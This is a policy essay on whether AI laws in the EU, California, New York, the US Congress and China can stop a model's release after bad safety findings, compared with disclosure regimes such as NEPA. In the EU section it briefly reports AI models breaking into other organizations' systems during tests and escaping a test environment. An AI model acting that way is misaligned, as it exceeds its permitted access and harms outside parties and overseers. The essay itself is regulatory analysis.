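Press accounts differ on whether the Commission can act before a model reaches the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests otherwise. It explains that the Act regulates only models on the EU market, and that two provisions exclude models still used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

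A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a position in between. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers doubt this because the models were still in testing. The disagreement could lead to the first court case between the Commission and a developer.

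The official's broad reading covers accidents, so even that reading would not help the Commission stop an ordinary launch. On either reading, the Commission would have no power over an unreleased model that stayed in its test environment, however bad the test results were. Stan's account is hard to reconcile with the official's statement, which is probably the better guide to what the AI Office will do.

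Some duties apply before the launch. A developer must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or when it knows the model will, and this can happen during training. The AI Office may therefore know that a powerful model is coming. A signatory must also finish its assessment by the time it places the model on the market, and Article 55 would make little sense if a non-signatory could wait until after the launch to start looking for risks. The Commission can check compliance afterwards and impose a fine. The law therefore gives a developer a reason to stop before release, but officials can intervene only once the model is out.

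If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the AI Office could still prevent most of the harm by intervening quickly after launch. It could prevent much less harm if the model's weights had been published.

The duty's effect on internal use is even less certain. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) read the Act as probably covering a company that builds a model into a system for its own use, with a narrow exception for systems that serve only scientific research. But the AI Office receives a detailed Model Report only when a model goes on the market. Until then, the Office relies mainly on the company's framework, which describes its general approach and may reveal little about a particular model. Kwon and Casper also point out that developers decide which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment, so a company that improves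 an internal model every week could go a long time without judging any change material.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first information requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq dates them to August 29. They were the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set of questions concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The requests did not imply that any company had broken the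 law.

Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on one case, the "RubyGems" incident, though it was in contact with the AI Office. The Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, so OpenAI may not have broken the rules.

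On October 9, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, convened the panel of scientific experts that advises the AI Office. Within days, the press reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额* reported on October 15 that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary explanations insufficient and formally requested details of their safeguards, outside evaluations and monitoring. The office had not announced any breach or penalty. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also described the inquiry as an investigation and noted that lawyers disputed the Act's reach.

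On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, though "investigation" was probably too strong a word for this. A few days later Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that opening investigations was still only a possibility and that the first actions are always requests for information, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Office asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. All the companies had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies.

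Virkkunen said the two companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This is a serious problem for a law that relies on developers to assess their own models, because a company can't judge a risk unacceptable if it hasn't noticed the behavior that creates it.

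At a summit in Dublin, she also said that global competition was so fierce that companies didn't seem to spend enough time and resources testing their models, newmoney's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports. Experts, she added, needed adequate time to test models before they were widely used. The AI Office could treat a rushed assessment as a breach of the duty to evaluate, but only after the launch.

All these steps were requests for information or advice. None of them ordered a developer to delay, restrict or withdraw a model.

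A company might also hold back a model only in Europe without being ordered to. Unless it had found a systemic risk that it could not yet reduce enough, the delay would not be evidence that the duty to mitigate works. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. But Article 55 did not yet apply, and Meta's dispute with regulators was about using Europeans' personal data for training.

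## Whether any law forbids release on a bad finding

No American frontier AI law forbids a developer from releasing a model because of what its safety tests found. The legislatures of California and New York each passed such a ban, but California's governor vetoed one and New York repealed the other. Of the laws described so far, the EU's comes closest because it requires developers to mitigate risks, though they mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

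A law can block a release in several ways. Suppose tests show that a new model can guide a beginner through building a biological weapon, and that the filters meant to prevent this often fail. A ban on unsafe release would stop the launch, but a ban on unassessed release would allow it because the developer has done the tests. If officials could only issue stop orders, the developer could launch the model and keep it available until ordered to stop. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model on the market works this way.

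Only a ban on unsafe release makes the finding itself decisive, as the Endangered Species Act did for the Tellico Dam.

### The ban California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned unsafe releases. According to the official summary in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer could not make a model available for commercial or public use "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

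The ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. A company could not have had its programmers use a dangerous model for ordinary work, even if it kept the model off the market.

Before training began, the developer had to write a protocol that included a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no such rule, which is one reason lawyers can recommend vague wording in the frameworks it requires.

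From 2028, an earlier version of the bill would have required a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before release, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill that passed in August required annual audits instead. The committee said that even the June version was not a licensing scheme. This was mostly right, since no official had to approve a model, but requiring a certificate from a state-accredited auditor is close to requiring a licence.

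The June version would have made it easier for California to punish an unsafe release than to prevent one. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer or order a model deleted, but only after harm or when there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Otherwise the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and up to 30% for a later violation.

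### Eight days in New York

New York's legislature passed its own ban in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

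If a terrorist used a model to build such a weapon, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the terrorist's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm. These conditions would have protected a developer whose model only repeated what a library book contained, but probably not one that had seen its filters fail in tests.

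Like SB 1047, the original RAISE Act treated many internal uses as deployment. It required appropriate safeguards before deployment, and test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction to stop a launch, which SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for.

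To do so, the state would have had to know about the bad finding. The act required companies to keep their test results but not to send them to anyone, and it didn't require audits. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists an audit requirement among the things the later amendment removed, but legislators had taken it out before they passed the bill. An attorney general would have depended on an employee coming forward, or on a subpoena issued for some other reason.

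Governor Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. The replacement bill, as introduced in January 2026, repeals the whole original article and contains no ban on unsafe release (New York State Senate, 2026). Cooley also reports that the amended law removes the ban.

On a plain reading, New York had a ban on unsafe release in force for eight days in March 2026. The original act was to take effect on March 19, 90 days after it became law. On March 27, Hochul signed the replacement, which postponed the start date to January 1, 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)* lists the act as in force from March 19, although another entry from the same tracker describes that date as the beginning of a grace period.

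The gap probably made no practical difference. The amendment had passed its second chamber on March 11 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), so developers knew the ban was about to end and the attorney general had little reason to prepare a case.

### How a court would have judged "unreasonable risk"

Neither California's definitions nor New York's specify when a risk becomes unreasonable. In both states, the developer would have judged this first, using a testing procedure it had written. If the attorney general had sued, a court would have decided whether the developer had judged correctly. California's June draft required a new state office to propose model jury instructions, which implies that some of these cases were expected to reach juries.

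American courts have long experience with the phrase from negligence law, where they usually compare a risk with the cost of avoiding it. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. Someone is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

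Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that causes $10 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $10 million. A better filter would cost $2 million and halve the probability, preventing $5 million of expected loss, so launching without it would be unreasonable. With the filter, the remaining expected loss is $5 million. If the company could avoid that loss only by canceling a release worth $300 million to itself and its customers, the formula would favor release.

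If the original probability were instead 1 in 10, the filter would leave an expected loss of $500 million, and the developer should cancel the release. Tests can show that a model gives useful help with a weapon, but not how many people will try to build one or how many will succeed. Two honest experts could easily disagree about the probability by a factor of 100, which is how much it differs between these two cases.

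A court wouldn't have to apply the formula mechanically, and a jury might be much less willing than an economist to accept a chance of mass death in exchange for revenue. But "unreasonable" implies some weighing of benefits, which the Supreme Court ruled out under the Endangered Species Act in *TVA v. Hill*. The bans California and New York passed were therefore less strict than that Act, even though they addressed far worse harms than the extinction of a small fish species.

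### Whether New York was right to delete its ban

In her approval memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She was describing the bill as a whole. Her first counterproposal replaced the original text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The ban may have been dropped simply because California's law didn't have one.

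Still, Hochul's objection applies to the ban more than to almost anything else in the act. A developer could test a model for months and decide in good faith that the risk was reasonable, only for a judge to rule two years later that it was not. By contrast, a company can check in advance whether its framework covers a list of topics. In her message, which *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes at greater length, Hochul presents frameworks with "standardized criteria" as part of the remedy.

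A ban can also discourage thorough testing. The best evidence against a company that released a dangerous model would be its own bad test results, so its managers might prefer tests unlikely to find much. The original act partly guarded against this by requiring a detailed testing procedure, but it let the company choose the procedure.

The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the rewrite because it would reduce "patchwork policy" and give companies clearer expectations across state lines. Consistency is a weaker argument for dropping this clause, because the final act still differs from California's in its penalties, its deadline for reporting incidents and its registration requirement. If developers can cope with those differences, they could probably have coped with one more.

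Senator Andrew Gounardes, the act's Senate sponsor, argued for the original version by comparing AI models to cars. Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* reports that he asked colleagues whether they would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags. The comparison supports a legal minimum, but New York's ban gave AI developers nothing as precise as the federal seatbelt standards, which car makers must meet and can test a car against before selling it.

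A vague legal standard can work if someone is responsible for applying it in advance. Federal law uses the standard "unreasonable risk" for new chemicals. Since 2016, manufacturers have generally had to wait to produce a new chemical until the Environmental Protection Agency decides whether it presents such a risk, so they don't have to guess how the standard applies.

The strongest reason to keep the clause was that some cases would be clear. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a ban limited to extreme cases "the bare minimum that Californians should expect". A company whose tests showed that beginners could build a weapon, and whose filters kept failing, couldn't plausibly claim not to know what "unreasonable" meant. The clause would have covered that company even if its framework promised nothing. Deleting the clause removed this protection to solve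 a problem that mainly affects borderline cases. Legislators could have dealt with those cases by letting the state's new AI office write tests for particular risks.

The office's existing power to make rules is hard to read as permission to restore a ban that the legislature had just repealed. The act still declares that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models", but only in its statement of the legislature's intent, which resembles the declarations of policy in section 101 of NEPA.

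### The FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model

The most developed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would let the government issue stop orders. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles the state laws. A developer would have to publish a report on each model "before, or concurrently with" releasing it. As in New York, a large developer would also have to file a disclosure statement first, but it would contain no risk findings. The bill would improve on the state laws by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, which would give developers less freedom to write lenient ones.

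Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could therefore act before or after release. The European Commission probably can't act before release or stop internal use if the model stays in its test environment.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the facts. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. The provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which requires written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.

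If a developer received a provisional order on March 1, it would have until March 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Without a final order, the provisional one would lapse by April 15. A final order issued that day would run until July 14. The developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise.

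Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. That is less than two hours of revenue for Anthropic at its May 2026 rate, so the fine alone might not deter a large developer. But a court would have to order compliance, and anyone who willfully broke that order could go to prison for up to ten years. Executives would probably be less willing to risk prison than a fine paid by the company.

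The bill leaves unclear how urgent a risk must be for section 8 to apply. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. The Secretary could argue that a catastrophic risk is "present" as soon as a model poses it, even if nobody is likely to be hurt for a year. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, since every catastrophic risk would then qualify. If courts accepted the Secretary's reading, section 8 could stop many more releases than its title suggests, since the title refers to emergency orders.

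### Who would tell the Secretary

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. The verifier would examine the developer's framework, safeguards and internal use of models, and report to the developer and the government at least every six months. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

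The verifier's ordinary standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is very close to the calculation that "unreasonable risk" would have required, but an expert with access to the company's test results would make it while the model was in use or under development, instead of a jury making it after the event.

A verifier could find that a model fails this standard without finding an emergency. It would then recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The bill penalizes a developer for not replying, but not for replying that it will change nothing. Regulations might fill this gap, because the Under Secretary has to write provisions on when corrective action is mandatory. Without such provisions, the developer, like the Forest Service in *Robertson*,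 would be free to go ahead once it had met the procedural requirements.

Verifiers would have some reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits, so they could criticize a client without fearing a claim if something later went wrong. But the immunity would also protect careless verifiers, and developers would still choose which licensed verifier to hire.

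### Why an emergency power is not prior approval

If a law requires prior approval, a model stays unreleased while the official responsible is busy, uncertain or short of staff. Section 8 instead lets the developer release the model unless the Secretary makes a finding against it, so the same problems would leave a dangerous model on the market.

The timetable makes this more serious. If a verifier reads a bad test result on Tuesday morning and immediately concludes that the risk is imminent, it has until Friday morning to tell the Secretary. The company could launch on Thursday without breaking any rule against release, because the bill contains none and no order exists yet. The Secretary could stop a model on the company's own servers the following week. If the company had published the weights, the order would bind the company and anyone working with it, but others who had already downloaded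 the model could keep using it.

The Under Secretary could also demand a special assessment at any time, for example after a substantial change to a model. The company wouldn't have to wait for the result before launching, so the assessment isn't a condition for release either.

There are good reasons to prefer an emergency power. It leaves most releases alone, requires the government to give reasons, and expires unless officials renew it. It would also be the only lawful way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would limit the informal approvals Dean Ball complained about. But officials could claim to be acting on some other ground, so the limit may be easy to avoid.

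Section 9 of the bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations in several areas, including any requirement that a developer obtain outside certification or "other approval as a condition of" release. California's abandoned plan for auditors' certificates would clearly be barred. New York's deleted ban might not be, because it required no certificate or disclosure. Developers would probably argue that section 9 blocks it anyway, since the bill's list of powers that states keep excludes rules that impose substantive obligations on developers regarding release.

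### Making assessment a condition of launch

A Senate bill would come closer to requiring approval before release, but it sets no safety standard for models to meet. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would create a testing program for advanced AI at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release a covered model unless they took part and gave the department the information it requested. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

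This condition bans release without an assessment. A developer that took part in the program and got alarming results would have met the condition, and nothing in the condition itself would stop the launch. The government would at least know about the results, and Congress could use them to write a stricter rule, which is partly the purpose of the program.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. This category covers most public chatbots. In practice, the company submits its assessment to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and waits for the filing to go through before it opens the service to the public.

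The assessment has numerical pass marks. Guidance issued in 2024 by China's national cybersecurity standards committee told companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to check samples of the model's answers, at least 90% of which had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it shouldn't answer, and to answer nearly all of a set of harmless ones, so a company couldn't pass with a model that refused everything. A national standard replaced this guidance in November 2025.

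Under these rules, companies can't lawfully offer a failing model to the public until they fix it, which gives them a clear reason to do so. The authorities had accepted around 300 services by the end of 2024, so a release condition evidently doesn't have to halt an industry.

But the tests mostly check a model's output for content that threatens state power or "core socialist values", discrimination, violations of privacy and breaches of intellectual property. The 2024 guidance told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or help make weapons, but it set no pass mark for these dangers. A model could therefore be very good at breaking into computer networks and still pass. The rules also don't apply to internal research or to services offered only abroad.

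A pass mark is much easier to set for forbidden answers than for catastrophic risk. An examiner can read 1,000 answers and count the bad ones. But even one successful design for a dangerous virus might be too many, and the examiner may not be able to tell whether a design would work. China's system also depends on officials whose decisions companies can't easily challenge, which is close to what Ball feared from federal approval. The system is good evidence that a government can make developers wait for a test result before launch, but it does little to show that anyone yet has the right test for catastrophic risk.

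## How disclosure has changed decisions under other laws

The state AI laws don't ban unsafe releases, so they can influence releases only through the information they make developers produce. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, too recently for good statistics on whether this works. Researchers have had decades to study NEPA, the federal register of toxic emissions, and posted restaurant hygiene grades. Their results are less encouraging than supporters of disclosure tend to assume, and the evidence for the most famous success is weaker than it first appeared.

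### Projects that changed under NEPA

In 1992 Energy Secretary James Watkins told a House committee that he had put off choosing a technology for making tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons, while his department studied the environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). He said "Thank God for NEPA" because there had been heavy pressure to choose, and he thought an early choice could have been wrong for the country.

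A few years later, the draft impact statement for the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory gave little attention to wildfire. Commenters pointed this out, the Department of Energy added a wildfire analysis to the final version, and the laboratory cut back trees near vulnerable buildings. In May 2000 a large fire burned across part of the site, and the clearing helped limit the damage.

Defenders of NEPA have retold both stories many times. They show that a study can change a decision, but not how often it does.

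Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) gives a more general explanation, based on the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. To write impact statements, both agencies had to hire environmental specialists, who then argued internally for changes. The specialists had more influence when outside groups could support them with a lawsuit. Tsuda adds that disclosure makes officials hesitant because it gives opponents something to organize around, and that the political and administrative burdens can decide whether a project goes ahead.

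Counting the affected projects is much harder. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) followed 355 projects whose final impact statements came out between 2010 and 2018. By the fall of 2022, 47% were operating, 24% were under construction, 16% were still in planning and 14% had been abandoned. These figures don't show how many projects were abandoned because of the statements. A pipeline can also fail because the price of gas drops, and there was no comparison group of similar projects without a statement. The sample also excludes any project that an agency dropped after reading an alarming draft, which would be NEPA's clearest success.

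### Promising mitigation to avoid the full study

*Building a Comprehensive NEPA Database to Facilitate Innovation*, from the Federation of American Scientists, includes an estimate that 1% of NEPA reviews are full impact statements, 5% are shorter assessments and 94% are routine exemptions. Clean Air Task Force (2026) puts the exempt share at 91% for energy-related actions.

NEPA may affect more projects because agencies try to stay out of that 1%. If a new road would destroy a wetland, the agency can promise to restore another wetland nearby, conclude that the remaining harm is not significant, and finish with a short assessment. Lawyers call this a "mitigated FONSI" (finding of no significant impact). *Robertson* held that NEPA doesn't require agencies to mitigate harm, but they often do it anyway to avoid a full study, which has taken years on average. *Let's Bring a Bit of Substance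 to NEPA* calls this a "somewhat backhanded" way of encouraging mitigation.

Agencies that issue mitigated findings of no significant impact (FONSIs) don't always carry out the promised measures and may not check whether they worked, according to Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011). Rawlins (2007) argues in *Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI* that the practice has degraded the protection NEPA offers. In 2011 the Council on Environmental Quality's *Memorandum for Heads of Federal Departments and Agencies* accepted mitigated findings on condition that someone committed to do the work and that the agency set up a way to ensure it happened. The Council has since withdrawn that guidance.

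Under SB 53, by contrast, a large developer must provide the same summaries however dangerous its model is, so making the model safer doesn't reduce its paperwork. The closest equivalent is in the companies' own frameworks, which require extra safeguards only for models that reach a threshold. This gives developers a reason to make models safer, but also a reason to interpret test results favorably.

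### How often lawsuits win delay

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) analysed government figures on 1,499 NEPA lawsuits filed between 2001 and 2013. It estimated that opponents challenged about one NEPA decision in 450. The government won 63.3% of the final outcomes and lost 18.6%, and most of the rest were settlements. Plaintiffs obtained a temporary order in 128 suits, about one in 12. Courts also issued 118 permanent injunctions and sent 226 decisions back to the agency.

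Bennon and Wilson object that the one-in-450 figure is misleading because almost all the actions counted are minor and exempted. Of the 355 large projects they studied, opponents sued over 28%, including half of the pipelines and nearly two-thirds of the solar plants. Releasing a frontier model is more like building a pipeline than taking a minor exempted action, so the 28% figure is more useful here.

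A lawsuit can cause a long delay even if it fails. Bennon and Wilson cite a study of Forest Service cases in which the median time to a result was 534 days. They also cite a survey of how Forest Service officials decided whether a project needed a full environmental impact statement. The officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the project's likely effects on the environment. The threat of a suit therefore affects many more decisions than injunctions do.

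All these figures predate *Seven County*, in which the Supreme Court complained that NEPA had become "a blunt and haphazard tool employed by project opponents" (quoted in Thomas, Howe and colleagues, *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?*, 2026). Opponents will probably win less often from now on.

### Sax's objection

In "The (Unhappy) Truth About NEPA" (1973), the law professor Joseph Sax predicted that agencies would learn to write documents that survived in court and carry on as before. He called the faith in procedural reform "about nine parts myth and one part coconut oil", and he knew of no solid evidence that making officials write detailed findings improved their decisions.

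Impact statements have grown longer. Bennon and Wilson report that state highway departments drafted 423 of them in the summer of 1971, most shorter than 15 pages. The Utah railway's statement 50 years later had more than 3,600 pages. In *Toward a smarter NEPA*, Karkkainen attributes the growth to fear of litigation, which leads agencies to substitute quantity for quality. The Council on Environmental Quality's own study of the law after 25 years similarly found that some agencies treated the statement as an end in itself.

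Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent less time on their analysis faced more lawsuits. They take this as a reason not to rush the work, but it fits Sax's theory equally well, since a long document is harder to challenge in court whether or not anyone used it to make the decision. Sax was probably right about how agencies used the documents but too pessimistic about whether the process would improve projects. Agencies did reduce some harm because they feared the process, though what officials learned from it may have had little to do with that.

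### Toxic emissions

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress passed a law that makes American factories report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they emit. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting law doesn't limit the emissions.

The inventory seemed to work well. For the industries and chemicals covered from the start, reported emissions fell by about 46% between 1988 and 1999. James Hamilton found in "Pollution as News" (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997) showed that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries.

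Reported drops in emissions may not reflect real ones, because companies estimate their own emissions and the law doesn't require them to install monitors. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the readings did not match the large drops reported for lead and nitric acid. Factories also have to report a chemical only if they use more than a set amount. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that this threshold could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts, because a factory that drops just below it appears to have stopped emitting the chemical.

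Other policies, including stricter air pollution rules, pushed emissions down in the same years. Because the reporting duty began everywhere at once, researchers could not compare factories that had to report with similar ones that did not. Some of the decline was surely real. The share price results suggest that disclosure caused part of it, but nobody knows how much.

Private groups can enforce the duty through a citizen suit, a lawsuit that a statute allows members of the public to bring against a violator. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), an environmental group notified a Chicago company that it had not filed its reports for years. The threat of a lawsuit led the company to file them all before the group sued. The Supreme Court threw the case out because a judgment could no longer remedy any harm to the group.

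### Restaurant grades and water bills

Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in January 1998, after a television station filmed conditions in some kitchens. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) studied the rule's effects by using differences in when cities within the county adopted it. They found that inspection scores rose, diners' spending began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. For years the grading rule was the standard example of a disclosure law that protected people from harm.

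Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the result on illness with more hospital data and found that it didn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, so hospital admissions would have fallen anyway. They also found the same apparent effect in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading.

Their reanalysis doesn't rule out that restaurants became cleaner. Inspection scores rose, but inspectors may have become more generous once a single point could decide whether a restaurant got an A. Ho had earlier found that almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so the grades did little to help diners choose between restaurants.

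A study of drinking water gives stronger evidence that disclosure changes behavior. Federal law requires water companies to report on contamination to their customers every year, and large utilities must mail the report to each household. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts and estimated that the mailing requirement cut violations of drinking water standards by 30% to 44%. Customers can't switch suppliers, so competition doesn't explain the drop. Managers may have feared angry calls and local politicians, or disliked reporting their failures to everyone they served.

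### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest attack on mandatory disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that a disclosure rule succeeds only if lawmakers pick the right information, companies present it honestly, and people notice it, read it, understand it and use it to choose better. Each step often fails, and people already receive so many disclosures that a new one competes with all the others for their attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say lawmakers keep passing these rules because they cost the government little and offend almost nobody. They add that once lawmakers have passed one, they feel less need for a rule that would work.

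The main reply is that most people don't have to read disclosures, because a journalist, an investor or an advocacy group can read a technical report on their behalf. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already argued in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure can work when the people who use it and the companies that produce it make it part of their routine decisions. The reply answers much of the criticism as it applies to AI. Ordinary chatbot users will never open a transparency report, but the Midas Project read OpenAI's within days.

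The worry that disclosure laws displace stronger rules is harder to dismiss. The California Legislature's analysis describes SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" after the veto of SB 1047, and New York replaced a ban on unsafe release with a near copy of SB 53. Perhaps neither state would have kept a ban anyway. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider's theory predicts this substitution, and Fung and his colleagues' reply doesn't address it.

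### What SB 53 has and lacks

Where disclosure seems to have changed conduct, readers could compare the figures, someone with the power to act received them in time, and ignoring them had consequences. A handful of laws can't prove that these features made the difference, but they are reasonable conditions to check SB 53 against.

Readers can compare factories by the pounds of a named chemical they report, and restaurants by the letter grade they display. SB 53 asks for summaries but lets each developer choose the form. One company could report the percentage of harmful requests its filters blocked while another wrote that its model "did not meaningfully increase risk", and a reader couldn't rank the two.

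Redaction makes the comparison harder. In AGORA's copy of the Act, a developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the type of redaction and the reason, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act doesn't direct any official to check the redactions, but to withhold a chemical's name from the emissions inventory, a factory has to justify the claim to the EPA, which can reject it.

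**Disclosure can change decisions when its audience is able to act on it.** A diner who dislikes what a restaurant discloses can eat elsewhere. An AI developer's customers can switch too, but they are not the people most at risk. Someone who dies in an attack that a model made possible may never have used the model, and customers may prefer a more capable model even if it is more dangerous.

Employees are a better audience because they can see a bad result before launch. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. An employee can therefore report a dangerous planned release even if the developer is fully following its framework. The report can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem. These protections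 don't cover an employee who goes to a journalist.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue on terms that are strong for an employment law. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

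The weakness of the whistleblower protections in California's AI law is how few people they cover. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to see a bad test result probably doesn't qualify, and neither does an outside contractor. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but not those who report a dangerous release that breaks no rule. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the protection the law gives safety staff, but it is fairly accurate for everyone else at the company.

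SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report only by the time a model launches. The emissions inventory shows that late disclosure can still work if the conduct repeats, because a company embarrassed by last year's figures can cut this year's emissions. Developers release new models every few months, so the reaction to one report could improve the next release. This helps somewhat with moderate harms. It helps much less with catastrophic harms, which the first bad release might cause, or with models whose weights the developer has published.

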